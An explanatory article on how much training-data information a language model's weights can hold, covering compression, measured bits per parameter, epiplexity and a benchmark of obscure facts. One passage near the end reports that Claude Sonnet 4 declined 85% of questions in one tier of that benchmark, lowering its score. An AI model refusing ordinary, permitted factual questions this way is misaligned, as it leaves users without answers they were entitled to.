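# How much information pretraining puts into a language model's parameters

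## What is being counted when we count a model's bits?

A large language model is a neural network that takes the beginning of a passage and assigns a probability to every word or piece of a word that could come next. Developers train it by running it over an enormous collection of text and adjusting its internal numbers, step by step, to improve its predictions. The finished numbers take up much less space than the text. A small model's numbers fit on a memory stick, while its training text would fill several large hard drives.

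How much of the information in the training text ends up in a model's parameters, and which parts? The answer matters for privacy because a model that has stored a document may reproduce it. It also matters for alignment, the effort to give AI systems the values their developers intend. Developers do much of that work late in training, with far less data than the model has already processed. The amount of information each stage supplies partly determines whether late training can build a value or only select one the model already has.

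The answer depends on which of four quantities one counts. The first is the size of the data, the number of bits needed to write them down as they stand. The second is their unpredictable content, the bits that remain after a good predictor has removed the regularities. The third is their learnable structure, the regularities that a network can find and reuse. The fourth is the network's storage capacity. For a typical model these quantities differ by factors of hundreds or thousands, and comparing the wrong two gives meaningless results.

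### Tokens, parameters and the stages of training

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. A separate program, the tokenizer, cuts the text into these tokens. The running example here is Llama 3 8B, which Meta released in April 2024. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes it. Far stronger models have followed, but Llama 3 8B's details are public and its numbers are round. Its vocabulary has about 128,000 tokens, and the average token covers 3.94 characters on a sample of English.

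The "8B" stands for 8 billion parameters, or weights, the adjustable numbers the network uses to turn a passage into 128,000 probabilities, one for each token that might follow. During training, the network predicts the next token at every position in a batch of text. An algorithm then works out which direction to shift each parameter to make the correct tokens more probable, shifts it slightly that way, and repeats the process with the next batch. Whatever the weights retain of the text comes from these small shifts, because training never copies the text into them directly.

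Pretraining is the first stage of training and by far the largest. Llama 3 was pretrained on about 15 trillion tokens, roughly half of them general knowledge, a quarter mathematics and reasoning, 17% computer code and 8% text in languages other than English. Datasets of this size are common. *Information Capacity* (Yuan, Shao and Li, 2025) reports about 18 trillion tokens for Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models, up from 7 trillion for Qwen2.

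Many developers then add mid-training, in which the model still predicts tokens but on a smaller, more carefully selected dataset. Meta calls its version annealing. When Meta annealed a pretrained Llama 3 8B on the practice problems from two mathematics benchmarks, scores on held-out problems rose by 24.0% on the easier benchmark and 6.4% on the harder one.

Post-training is the last stage and shapes the model's behavior. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to reproduce chosen example answers token by token. In reinforcement learning (RL), it produces its own complete attempts, called episodes, and training favors the ones that earn a high reward. For Llama 3, Meta avoided the more complex RL algorithms and combined SFT with direct preference optimization, which learns from pairs of answers where people preferred one to the other.

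The training stages use very different amounts of data. Marin, an open project, trained a model with the architecture of Llama 3.1 8B and published a log of the run. Pretraining and mid-training together used about 12.7 trillion tokens. The last main phase of mid-training used 1.34 trillion of those, 30% of them from sources such as scientific papers, mathematics and question-and-answer sites. SFT then used about 5 billion tokens, or one for every 2,400 used in the earlier stages.

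### Why prediction is compression

Suppose a sender and a receiver have the same language model, and the sender wants to transmit a text in as few bits as possible. The sender can use short codes for tokens to which the model assigns high probability and long codes for tokens to which it assigns low probability. At best, a token with probability p takes −log₂ p bits. A token with probability 1/2 takes 1 bit, one with probability 1/1,000 takes about 10 bits, and one with probability 0.99 takes about 1/70 of a bit.

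Nobody can send a fraction of a binary digit, but arithmetic coding gets around this by encoding a whole text as a single number between 0 and 1. *Language Modeling Is Compression* (Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues, 2023) works through the string AIXI, with single letters as tokens. The model in the example gives A a probability of 0.45, so A gets the interval from 0 to 0.45. After an A, the model gives I a probability of 0.6, so AI gets 60% of that interval, from 0.09 to 0.36. Each further letter narrows the interval in the same way. The sender then transmits the shortest binary fraction that lies safely inside the final interval, in this case the seven digits 0101010. The receiver runs the same model and recovers the text one letter at a time by checking which letter's interval contains the number.

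The width of the final stretch is the product of all the probabilities, and identifying a stretch of width w takes about −log₂ w bits. The bits for each letter therefore add up: 1.15 for the A, 0.74 for the first I, and so on. Rounding adds at most two bits for the text, however long it is. The total is the text's code length under that model.

If the model's probabilities were the true ones, the average code length would equal the entropy of the source, which Claude Shannon proved in 1948 is the lowest average any lossless code can achieve. A real model's probabilities are somewhat wrong, which raises the average code length to the cross-entropy. The cross-entropy per token is the loss that pretraining reduces, so a developer who trains a model to predict text is also training a compressor.

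Papers don't always report loss in bits. Training software usually computes the loss with natural logarithms, which gives a result in nats. One nat is about 1.44 bits, so a loss of 1.8 nats per token is about 2.6 bits per token. Some papers instead report perplexity, which is 2 raised to the loss in bits. A perplexity of 6 means the model's average loss is the same as if it were choosing among six equally likely tokens.

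Models that encode text in fewer bits also tend to do better on benchmarks. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly*, measured how well 31 public models compressed recent web text, code and mathematics papers, and compared the results with the models' average scores on 12 benchmarks. In each area the correlation between bits per character and score was about −0.95. They focused on models straight from pretraining, because post-training fits a model to questions and answers, after which it is no longer a compressor for arbitrary text.

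When a model is used to compress text, the receiver needs the model too in order to decompress it. Delétang and colleagues found that Llama 2 7B, an earlier Meta model, shrinks a one-gigabyte extract of Wikipedia to 8.9% of its size, while the standard program gzip shrinks it to 32.3%. But the model's weights take up 14 gigabytes, and including them makes the compressed version 14 times as large as the original. As Huang and colleagues point out, the size of the weights becomes negligible when the body of text is large enough, and pretraining data is large enough.

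### The running example in numbers

Writing down one token from a vocabulary of 128,000 without any prediction takes log₂ 128,000, or about 17 bits. Fifteen trillion tokens therefore take about 2.5 × 10¹⁴ bits.

How far a good model can compress them is less certain, because the loss depends on the text. *Float8@2bits* (Putzky, Genzel and colleagues, 2026) reports that Llama 3.1 8B, the July 2024 update of the running example, has a perplexity of 5.84 on a set of Wikipedia articles and 8.43 on filtered web pages, or 2.55 and 3.08 bits per token. Neither text resembles Meta's full mixture, which includes code and mathematics, so the 2.6 bits used here is a rough figure. An error of half a bit would change the total by about a fifth, which is small compared with the differences in the table.

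Each weight usually takes up 16 bits of storage, but its measured capacity is much lower. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) puts it at about 3.6 bits per parameter, based on training small networks on random strings until the networks could memorize no more.

| Quantity | Calculation | Bits | Bytes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the data | 15 trillion tokens × 17 bits | 2.5 × 10¹⁴ | 32 TB |
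| Unpredictable content (upper bound) | 15 trillion tokens × 2.6 bits | 4 × 10¹³ | 5 TB |
| Learnable structure | estimate to follow | ? | ? |
| Weights as stored | 8 billion parameters × 16 bits | 1.3 × 10¹¹ | 16 GB |
| Storage capacity of the weights | 8 billion parameters × 3.6 bits | 3 × 10¹⁰ | 3.6 GB |

Morris and colleagues open their paper with the same comparison but use different figures, around 32 GB for the 8 billion parameters and around 7 TB for the 15 trillion tokens. The 32 GB follows from a convention of counting 32 bits per weight. The 7 TB looks like a mistake, because it would leave 3.7 bits per token, enough to distinguish about 13 tokens, not 128,000. The token IDs alone need about 32 TB, and the text behind them needs more. Hugging Face's *FineWeb*, a public collection of 15 trillion tokens, occupies 44 TB of disk. The mistake doesn't affect the paper's capacity measurement,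 which uses synthetic data of exactly known entropy. But together the two figures put the ratio of data to weights at roughly 220 to 1, about nine times smaller than the table's 2,000 to 1.

### Why the gap is no paradox

Even after compression, the data are more than a thousand times larger than what the weights can hold. The network can still predict the data well because it doesn't have to store a text to predict it.

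No code can compress a file of a million fair coin flips below a million bits on average, yet the best possible predictor of those flips is the one-line rule that heads and tails are equally likely every time. A network that follows this rule has learned everything there is to learn about the coin without storing any of the flips.

Ordinary training data contain a lot of material like this. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) separates the random information in a dataset from its structural information, which it names epiplexity. Its examples of random information include configuration files full of API keys (long random passwords that programs use) and photographs with the pixels shuffled. Even a perfect predictor has an average loss of 128 bits on a new key of 32 random hexadecimal digits. The table counts those bits as unpredictable content, but the weights don't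 need to store any of them. A network can lower its loss on a particular key by memorizing it, but it can't do this for many keys. If Llama 3 8B used its entire capacity to store such details, it could hold less than a tenth of a percent of the unpredictable content.

*Requential Coding* (Qiu, Finzi and colleagues, 2026) states the argument exactly. It adds up the code length of every batch in training, each measured just before the model first trains on it. On average, this sum equals the entropy of the data, which no model can reduce, plus the approximation error, which is the extra bits needed because the model's probabilities differ from the true ones. The approximation error per batch shrinks as the model improves, but the entropy accumulates at the same rate even if the model stops learning. Most of the 4 × 10¹³ bits could therefore be the entropy of trillions of tokens, with very little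 of it passing into the weights.

The predictable part of the data also needs explaining, since it is the larger part. Weights that occupy 1.3 × 10¹¹ bits reduce the data from 17 bits per token to 2.6, which saves about 2 × 10¹⁴ bits, or well over a thousand for each bit of weights. This is possible because regularities recur. Storing the fact that "United" often precedes "States" or "Kingdom" takes a handful of bits and saves a few bits at each of millions of occurrences.

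The split between the predictable and unpredictable parts of a text depends on the model and on how much preceding text it can use. A model's code length is only an upper bound on the entropy, as Scheibner, Smith and Bialek (2025) stress in *Large language models and the entropy of English*. They gave four models stretches of real text and measured how the number of bits needed to encode the next character changes with the amount of preceding text. On web pages, this number was still falling at around 10,000 characters, with no sign of leveling off, so some text that looks random given only the preceding paragraph is predictable given the rest of the chapter. They also followed one model through its training and found that it quickly learned to use nearby text but took longer to learn to use distant text. A better predictor than Llama 3 8B would move bits out of the unpredictable row.

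How much learnable structure a dataset contains also depends on the learner's computing power. Finzi and colleagues use the example of a pseudorandom number generator, a short program whose output looks like coin flips. Anyone who has the program and its starting value can predict the output perfectly, but the output is noise to a predictor that lacks the starting value and has only a realistic amount of computing time. A network trained on it will learn next to nothing. How much learnable structure there is for the 8-billion-parameter network in the table is still an open question, but the structure it absorbed had to fit within the same 3 × 10¹⁰ bits or so as everything else it retained.

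## How many bits can a network's parameters hold?

The estimate that Llama 3 8B can hold 3 × 10¹⁰ bits comes from multiplying its 8 billion parameters by 3.6 bits per parameter, a figure from experiments on networks at least 400 times smaller. Whether the estimate is sound depends on what those experiments measured and on whether capacity keeps growing in proportion to size.

A perceptron, the simplest kind of neural network, multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the results and answers yes or no according to the sign of the sum. Suppose someone labels random points yes or no by flipping a coin, then looks for weights that reproduce the labels. Thomas Cover showed in 1965 that, for large n, a perceptron with n weights can almost always reproduce the labels of fewer than 2n points and almost never those of more. Elizabeth Gardner reached the same limit in 1988 with methods from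 statistical physics. Each label carries one bit, so a perceptron stores at most 2 bits per weight. The limit applies even to weights of unlimited precision, because they affect the answer only through a weighted sum.

Morris and colleagues note that nobody has yet extended such theory to multi-layer transformers, the design used in modern language models, so the figures for those networks come from experiments.

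### Random strings

Morris and colleagues define a network's capacity as the most information it can retain about any training dataset. Capacity in this sense depends on the training procedure as well as the network, since a better procedure might fit more information into the same weights.

Ordinary text is a poor material for measuring it. A network that predicts an English sentence well may have memorized the sentence or may simply know English, and the code length alone doesn't distinguish the two. Morris and colleagues remove the second possibility by training on random strings. They draw every token independently and with equal probability from a vocabulary of V tokens, so N strings of S tokens contain exactly

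N × S × log₂ V bits.

They train a network on the strings, compute the code length of those same strings under the trained network, and subtract:

bits memorized = N × S × log₂ V − code length under the trained network.

A network that assigns every token the same probability scores zero, and one that has memorized every string scores close to the full information content of the data. The experimenters repeat the procedure with more and more strings and take the largest score as the network's capacity.

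In most of the experiments, the vocabulary size V is 2,048 and the string length S is 64, so each token carries 11 bits and each string 704. One test used 4,096 strings and a network of roughly 670,000 parameters. The strings contain 2.88 million bits, of which the network memorized 2.29 million. The remaining 0.59 million bits average about 145 per string, so encoding a string takes about 145 bits on average with the network, compared with 704 without it.

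The same test shows the limit. When Morris and colleagues cut the strings to 32 tokens, the data shrank to 1.44 million bits and the network memorized practically all of them. Lengthening the strings to 256 tokens increased the data to 11.5 million bits, but the memorized total rose only to 2.44 million. Part of that rise comes from the extra parameters a network needs to handle longer strings.

The main experiments used networks with the architecture of GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, in sizes from about 100,000 to 20 million parameters. Each setting was run with five random seeds, and each run lasted a million steps, with 2,048 strings per step. In every network, the memorized total grew with the amount of data until it reached a plateau, whose height was roughly proportional to the number of parameters. The summary figure is 3.6 bits per parameter. Individual networks ranged from 2.86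 to 3.94, with an average of 3.51 and no consistent trend in depth or width. A later version of the work, *How much can language models memorize?*, an oral presentation at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, gives the same 3.6.

These networks were trained with 16-bit numbers. Switching to 32-bit numbers doubled the space each weight takes up but raised average capacity by only 9%, from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter. Most of the added precision therefore doesn't increase capacity, much as the perceptron's limit would suggest.

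The method is easy to apply to other kinds of network, but the capacity it measures can differ. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) uses the same 704-bit strings to measure adapters, the small sets of new weights that developers add to a finished model. In *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, Song and Ye (2026) applied the same subtraction to small two-layer transformers and found about 0.785 bits per parameter, less than a quarter of the 3.6 that Morris and colleagues found. Their networks were given a short equation and had to recall a single random answer, worth roughly 7 bits. The layers and training schedule also differed, so the comparison doesn't show which change lowered the capacity, only that 3.6 bits per parameter isn't a property of transformers in general.

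Song and Ye also measured how many passes over the data a network needs to memorize it. In their fitted curve, this number rises exponentially with the fraction of the network's capacity that the data would fill. Random answers that would fill a tenth of the capacity take about 37 passes, and answers that would fill half of it take about 3,100. They didn't fit the curve beyond roughly one half, but such a steep rise means a training run can easily end before the network is full.

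### Facts about invented people

Random strings can be used to measure raw storage, but people rarely need a language model to reproduce random text. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) measured how many bits of factual knowledge a network can hold. They used biographies of fictional people so they could control how much information there was to learn.

Each invented person has a name from a pool of 160 million, a pronoun, a birth date, a birth city, a university, a major and an employer. A program draws these at random from fixed lists and turns them into sentences such as "Anya Briar Forger was born on October 2, 1996." It has 50 sentence templates for each attribute and shuffles the sentence order, so a network can train on the same person's facts a thousand times without repeating a paragraph. Each time counts as one exposure.

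The lists allow about 2.1 × 10¹⁴ equally likely combinations of facts, so one person's facts contain 47.6 bits. Picking a name from the full pool takes 27.3 bits, but only 19.9 if the network has learned which names occur in a dataset of a million people. Knowing which names occur therefore adds about 7.3 bits per person. A million biographies contain about 55 million bits of knowledge, however many words the program uses to express it.

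Most of those words carry no facts. Allen-Zhu and Li accordingly ignore the average loss over the text and add up the code length only for the tokens that spell out names and facts. With code lengths in bits, they define the capacity ratio of a network with P parameters as

R = N × [(log₂ M − a) + (log₂ F − b)] / P,

where N is the number of people, M the number of possible names and F the number of possible combinations of facts. The network's average code length is a for a name and b for one person's facts. If the network has learned nothing, a and b equal the two logarithms and R is zero. If it knows everything, b is zero and a is log₂ N.

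A theorem relates these savings to the weights, and its simplest case is a counting argument. Suppose a network's weights can take W different settings, and someone draws N facts at random with T options for each, so there are Tᴺ possible datasets. A network that can answer perfectly whichever dataset it trains on needs a different setting for each dataset, so log₂ W must be at least N log₂ T.

Allen-Zhu and Li extend the argument to networks that make mistakes and that have to learn the names and the permitted values along with the facts. In their general setting, each person has K attributes, and the value of an attribute consists of C chunks. Each chunk comes from a list of D strings that belongs to the attribute, and each string has L tokens from a vocabulary of T. Leaving out minor terms, the bound is

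log₂ W ≥ N (log₂(M − N) − a) + N K (C log₂ D − v) + K D (log₂((Tᴸ − D)/D) − u),

where v is the network's average code length for a value and u its average code length for the first chunk of a value. The first term covers the names, the second the facts and the third the lists of permitted strings. The biography ratio omits the third term and so treats the lists as known.

The bound holds for any training algorithm, and it is tight. For a network that makes no errors, it nearly equals the number of bits needed to write down the dataset. But it holds only on average over random datasets. No such bound is possible for a fixed dataset, because a designer could build that dataset into the network's architecture, and the weights would not need to store any of it.

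Allen-Zhu and Li trained networks from scratch on between 10,000 and 10 million biographies, with 1,000 exposures per person. The networks had between 1 million and 500 million parameters and a lightly modernized GPT-2 architecture. At their best, they stored slightly over 2 bits per parameter, and none exceeded 2.3. When a dataset required no more than 1.8 bits per parameter, the networks learned nearly every fact in it.

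The figure stayed at 2 bits per parameter or above when the experimenters varied the number of attributes, the length of the values and the size of the lists over wide ranges. The Llama and Mistral architectures came close to it, as did networks without feed-forward layers, where many researchers think a transformer stores facts. The result requires many exposures, and with only 100 the ratio falls to about 1.

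They also tested whether the networks could use the stored information. They trained each network further on questions and answers about half of the people, such as their birthdays, and then asked it about the other half. The networks answered most of these questions correctly. Only networks right at the limit of their capacity lost much accuracy, by a factor of about 1.2.

Allen-Zhu and Li calculate from the ratio that a 7-billion-parameter model can store 14 billion bits, which follows from the measurement if the ratio holds at that size. They also say that this exceeds the knowledge in English Wikipedia and English textbooks combined, but that comparison is a guess. They estimate that the two sources total about 20 billion words and believe, without having measured it, that those words contain less than 0.7 bits of knowledge each.

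### Rounded weights and experts

A 16-bit weight that stores 2 bits of facts seems to have a lot of unused capacity. Developers often take advantage of this to save memory by rounding a finished model's weights to fewer bits, which is called quantization. Allen-Zhu and Li tested how far the weights can be rounded before the model loses stored facts.

Rounding each weight to 8 bits, which leaves 256 possible values, had almost no effect, even on networks that were already full. An 8-bit weight can hold at most 8 bits, so these networks were storing facts at a quarter of the maximum. Rounding to 4 bits, or 16 possible values, cut storage to about 0.7 bits of knowledge per weight. A 4-bit weight could in principle hold 2 bits of knowledge, so the loss shows only that this way of rounding after training destroys much of what a full network has stored. Allen-Zhu and Li suggest that good 4-bit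 models may need rounding during training.

Many large models have a mixture-of-experts design, in which each layer contains many blocks, or experts, and each token passes through only a few of them. This makes it unclear whether to count all the parameters or only the ones a token uses. Allen-Zhu and Li built networks with 32 experts per layer that used 8.8% of their parameters on each token. Averaged over all parameters, capacity dropped by a factor of 1.3, to roughly 1.5 bits per parameter. It would have dropped about elevenfold if only the active parameters stored facts. Facts evidently spread across all the experts, so a mixture-of-experts model can hold nearly as much as an ordinary model with the same total number of parameters.

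### Why one method gives 2 and the other 3.6

Part of the difference comes from what each method counts. Random strings have no patterns to learn, and the method of Morris and colleagues counts every bit the network saves. A network trained on biographies must also learn the sentence templates, the vocabulary and how to link a name to facts that can appear in any order. This learning takes up weights, but the capacity ratio doesn't count it.

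The two kinds of network also differ in how often training repeats each item. A random-string network with 6.9 million parameters is full at about 36,000 strings, and it is trained on each of them more than 50,000 times over a million steps. A biography network gets 1,000 exposures to each fact. Allen-Zhu and Li doubt that longer training would raise their figure by much, but they didn't train for anywhere near 50,000 exposures.

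The ability to answer questions doesn't seem to account for the missing bits. Allen-Zhu and Li also trained networks on biographies whose wording never changed. Those networks could complete the original sentences but answer almost no questions about the people. They still stored only about 2 bits per parameter, slightly less than the networks trained on varied wording.

Allen-Zhu and Li derived the 2-bit figure from the code lengths of their trained 16-bit networks, and tested rounding separately. Morris and colleagues mistakenly describe the figure as an estimate obtained through quantization. Allen-Zhu and Li also leave out the parameters for vocabulary entries that never occur in their data, so they count 88 million parameters in the smallest GPT-2 instead of 124 million. This narrows the gap between the two papers' estimates, because counting all the parameters would push Allen-Zhu and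 Li's ratio below 2 for such a network.

Neither group varied these factors one at a time, so nobody can say how much each contributes. But the choice of capacity estimate makes little difference to the comparison between the data and the weights. The last column of the table shows the 4 × 10¹³ bits of unpredictable content in Llama 3 8B's training data divided by each estimate of the model's capacity.

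| Basis of the estimate | Bits per parameter | Capacity at 8 billion parameters | Unpredictable content ÷ capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random answers to short equations (Song and Ye) | 0.785 | 6 × 10⁹ bits | 6,400 |
| Facts after 1,000 exposures (Allen-Zhu and Li) | 2 | 1.6 × 10¹⁰ bits | 2,500 |
| Random strings, 16-bit training (Morris and colleagues) | 3.51 | 2.8 × 10¹⁰ bits | 1,400 |
| Random strings, 32-bit training (Morris and colleagues) | 3.83 | 3.1 × 10¹⁰ bits | 1,300 |
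| Every bit of a 16-bit weight | 16 | 1.3 × 10¹¹ bits | 300 |

Even if a network could use all 16 bits of every weight, the unpredictable content would be 300 times too large to fit.

### Do the figures hold for large models?

All the measured values in the table come from networks much smaller than Llama 3 8B. The random-string networks had at most about 20 million parameters and the biography networks about 500 million. Morris and colleagues warn that their results may not carry over to other data, architectures or training methods.

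The researchers derived a formula that predicts, from the ratio of a model's capacity to the size of its dataset, how well an outsider can tell which texts the model trained on. Its predictions were mostly within a few percentage points of the results for a larger network, a GPT-2 model with 1.5 billion parameters. This indirectly supports the idea that capacity grows in proportion to size, but it is weak evidence for the value of 3.6, because the formula contains adjustable constants that would compensate for a different value.

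Measuring capacity directly at full size would take a great deal of computation. One of Allen-Zhu and Li's large runs, which showed the network each of 10 million biographies 1,000 times, took 8.5 days on 64 Nvidia A100 data-center chips. At 2 bits per parameter, that many biographies fill a network of roughly 260 million parameters. An 8-billion-parameter network is about 31 times larger, so filling it would take 31 times as many facts and 31 times as much computation per token. The whole run would therefore take nearly a thousand times the computation.

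Any such measurement would also be only a lower bound, because gradient descent, which adjusts the weights in small steps, isn't guaranteed to find the weights that store the most information. A network that stores at most 3.6 bits per parameter under one training procedure might store more under another. The true maximum lies between the highest measurement and the number of bits each weight takes up.

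*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) tests how many obscure facts existing large models know. The benchmark has 1,400 questions whose answers a model can't work out by reasoning, such as the year a particular university opened. Li sorted the questions into seven tiers of obscurity using six reference models, from a Qwen model with half a billion parameters to Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. A question belongs to the third tier, for example, if the third-smallest reference model answers it correctly and the second-smallest doesn't. The seventh tier contains the questions that none of the six models answered correctly.

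Li then tested 93 models with published sizes, ranging from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, and fitted a straight line to the results:

accuracy = 0.242 + 0.159 × log₁₀(parameters in billions).

Every tenfold increase in size adds about 16 percentage points to accuracy. A typical 8-billion-parameter model should score about 39% and a typical 80-billion-parameter model about 54%. The fitted line accounts for 91% of the variance in accuracy among the 93 models, which come from 19 developers. The formula can also be run backwards to estimate a model's size from its score. When Li left each model out of the fit in turn and predicted its size, the typical error was a factor of 1.5, and 72% of the predictions fell within a factor of two. But the formula put Nvidia's Nemotron-70B at about 490 billion parameters and Meta's 109-billion-parameter Llama 4 Scout at about 18 billion.

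Accuracy rises only with the logarithm of model size, even if capacity grows in proportion to size. Li explains that a few facts occur very often in web text and a great many occur rarely, so learning progressively rarer facts takes much larger models. The exact shape of the relation should still be interpreted with caution, because the benchmark's construction also helps to produce the straight line. The reference models are very roughly evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale, and every tier has equal weight in the score, so a model that moves up past one reference model tends to gain about one tier. The line's slope is less informative than the fact that so many unrelated models lie near the line.

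The first version of the study had serious flaws. Sturb and LawrenceC (2026), in *Sanity-checking Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, reran its code and found that it raised negative tier scores to zero, although the paper stated the opposite. This helped small models most, because they guess wrong more often. Sturb and LawrenceC also flagged 131 of the 1,400 questions as ambiguous or wrong, many because two researchers or two towns share a name. Correcting both problems lowered the share of variance explained by model size from 92% to 82%, and the estimated size of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, whose real size is secret, from 9.7 trillion parameters to 1.5 trillion. Li replied that an AI agent had produced the paper, code and data in about four days, and conceded that the method can't reliably estimate the sizes of closed models.

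The figures of 0.159 and 91% come from Li's revised version, in which Li no longer penalizes wrong answers and drops 89 faulty questions. There, Li estimates that GPT-5.5 has 4.7 trillion parameters, with a plausible range from 1.5 to 15 trillion. Under other scoring rules, the share of variance explained ranges from 72% to 94%, but larger models score higher under all of them. The evidence that larger models recall more facts is therefore much stronger than the evidence for any single size estimate.

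Some of the scatter comes from refusals rather than storage. The scoring counts a refusal as ignorance, so a model that refuses often looks smaller than it is. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 scored 21.5 points below its predecessor, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and declined to answer 85% of the fifth-tier questions, compared with 15% for the older model. Li also excluded from the fit some models that refused excessively or that post-training had damaged, which makes the fit look tighter than it would with every model included.

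Among 41 mixture-of-experts models, the total number of parameters explains 67% of the variance in accuracy, while the number active on each token explains 41%, which agrees with the biography experiments. Sturb and LawrenceC think this contrast is overstated, because most of these models have 10 to 40 billion active parameters, and a narrow range makes any relation look weak. In the first version's data, size estimates based on active parameters were only about 13% less accurate than those based on total parameters.

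The other finding is that newer models do far better than older ones of the same size on reasoning benchmarks, but not on obscure facts. Across 100 models from September 2023 to June 2026, accuracy on obscure facts at a given size rose by 0.13 percentage points a month, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The rise would have been about 1.3 points a month if factual recall had improved at the rate one published estimate gives for other abilities. Sturb and LawrenceC tested the corresponding result in the first version under many assumptions, and it held each time.

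These results don't give a figure in bits per parameter. A founding year between 1500 and 2025 contains about 9 bits, so if the other answers are similar, all 1,400 contain around 13,000 bits. That is less than a millionth of what Llama 3 8B could hold at 3.6 bits per parameter. The lack of progress over time could mean that models of a given size were already full, but it could also mean that the training data rarely state the facts being tested. Li finds that models know a fact mainly when many documents state it, so a model with spare capacity will still miss a founding year that its training data mention only once or twice.

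## How much of the training data does a model actually learn?

A network's capacity limits how much it can learn, but a training run may end well below that limit. Llama 3 8B had 8 billion parameters before training, when its weights were random and contained nothing about language. The first table left the row for learnable structure blank. Filling it in requires a method that counts the bits training has put into the weights and excludes the bits that no model could have predicted.

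### A description in two parts

Statisticians separate structure from noise with the minimum description length principle. Suppose a sender has to transmit a model as well as the data. The sender first describes the model, then encodes the data with the model's help. The best model is the one that gives the smallest total:

total = bits for the model + bits for the data given the model.

A more detailed model takes more bits to describe but lets the sender encode the data in fewer bits. If a refinement takes 1,000 bits to describe and saves a hundredth of a bit per token, it saves as many bits as it adds after 100,000 tokens. On a shorter text, it makes the total message longer, so the amount of structure worth describing usually grows with the size of the dataset.

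Epiplexity, the measure of structural information that Finzi and colleagues introduced in January 2026, adds a limit on computing time. They take a dataset X, produced by some random process, and a time limit T. They then consider every program that can, within T steps, calculate the probability of any possible dataset of that size and also generate random datasets with those probabilities. Let M be the program that minimizes

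|M| + E[log₂ 1/M(X)],

where |M| is the program's length in bits, M(X) is the probability it gives the data, and E is the average over datasets the process might have produced. The epiplexity of X is the first term, |M|. The second term is the time-bounded entropy, the part of the data that still looks random to the best program.

A million coin flips have almost no epiplexity and a million bits of time-bounded entropy. An endless alternation of 0 and 1 has very little of either. Finzi and colleagues prove that, because of the time limit, the output of a good pseudorandom generator also has nearly maximal entropy and almost no epiplexity.

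Proving that a dataset has high epiplexity is much harder. Finzi and colleagues prove, under a standard assumption from cryptography, that some data have epiplexity that grows at least logarithmically with their size. Logarithmic growth is very slow, and their measurements on natural data suggest much faster growth. The evidence that real datasets have high epiplexity therefore comes from training networks.

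### Three rules for a row of cells

Their clearest example uses elementary cellular automata. These are rows of cells, each 0 or 1, in which a rule sets every cell's next value from its current value and those of its two neighbors. Finzi and colleagues trained transformers to predict, from a row of 64 cells, the row 48 steps later. They did this for three of the 256 possible rules, with networks of many sizes, and estimated both quantities for 100 million tokens of output.

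Under rule 15, each cell takes the opposite of its left neighbor's value. After 48 steps the reversals cancel out, leaving the original pattern shifted 48 cells to the right. The networks learned this almost at once, so both the epiplexity and the time-bounded entropy were low.

Rule 30 is hardly more complicated. A cell becomes 1 if exactly one of two conditions holds: its left neighbor is 1, or at least one of the cell itself and its right neighbor is 1. Yet the networks made no progress at predicting 48 steps ahead. The entropy was at its maximum, and the epiplexity was negligible.

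Under rule 54, a cell changes its value whenever at least one of its neighbors is 1. This produces small patterns that travel along the row and collide in regular ways. A network can learn to recognize these patterns and predict some of their behavior, and the loss kept falling slowly during training. Rule 54 had moderate entropy and by far the highest epiplexity of the three.

The programs that generate the three datasets differ only in an eight-bit rule number, so their length can't explain the differences in what the networks learned. Those differences come from what each rule does when applied 48 times, and from how much of that a network can work out with limited computation.

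A model given more computation doesn't always learn more structure. In another experiment with rule 54, Finzi and colleagues had some networks predict the row at 16 intermediate stages instead of predicting step 64 directly. With little computation, these networks did worse than the ones that predicted step 64 directly. Above a certain amount of computation, they suddenly did better and their estimated epiplexity dropped sharply, probably because they had learned to apply the rule repeatedly. Networks with too little computation to do this had to learn a larger collection of patterns. Finzi and colleagues don't expect such a drop for natural data with any realistic amount of computation, because the short program behind a web page, if there is one, would take far too long to run.

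### Text, chess and images

Finzi and colleagues then compared three kinds of natural data, with 5 billion tokens of each. The text came from web pages, and each character was one token. The chess data were records of online games. The images were small and grayscale, with one token per pixel. The largest networks had 160 million parameters.

Text had the most epiplexity, followed by chess and then images. The images contained the most information in total, but over 99% of it was random, such as the exact brightness of each pixel. Even for text, epiplexity was only a tiny fraction of the total information. Qiu and colleagues later ran a similar comparison with two controls, random strings and endlessly repeating strings. Both controls scored far below the images, and text again scored highest.

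Finzi and colleagues also used the chess data to test whether higher epiplexity makes a model more useful. They wrote each game in two orders, one with the moves first and one with the final position first. The moves-first order is easier to predict because the final position can be worked out from the moves. When the position comes first, a network has to infer how the game might have reached it. This order produced a higher loss and higher epiplexity.

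After further training on 50,000 examples of each new task, the networks trained on the harder order did as well as the others on chess puzzles and clearly better at judging which side was winning. This was a single comparison of small networks, and epiplexity measures only how much structure a model has learned, though that structure may be irrelevant to a given task. *Epiplexity Guided Data Selection and Generation for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2026) presents algorithms that select or generate data during training to raise the estimated epiplexity, and reports better results than earlier methods.

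### The area under the loss curve

Researchers can't search through every program for the best one, so they train neural networks and measure how many bits it takes to describe the result. Writing out the weights gives a poor measure, because a network trained on ten sentences has as many weights as the same network trained on ten trillion tokens. Prequential coding avoids this problem by describing how the network learned.

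*A compression perspective on curriculum learning*, a blog post by one of Finzi's co-authors, explains the method with a sender, Alice, and a receiver, Bob. Alice sends Bob a training script with a fixed random seed, so both start with the same untrained network. She encodes the first batch of data with that network and sends it. Both then train on the batch, which changes their networks in the same way, and Alice encodes the next batch with the improved network. At the end, Bob has all the data and the trained network, although Alice never sent any weights.

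On a graph of loss against tokens, the length of the whole message is the area under the curve, and most of it is the entropy of the data. To estimate what the model alone costs, researchers subtract the code length that the same data would have under the finished model:

bits in the model ≈ sum over all tokens of (loss when the token arrived − loss under the finished model).

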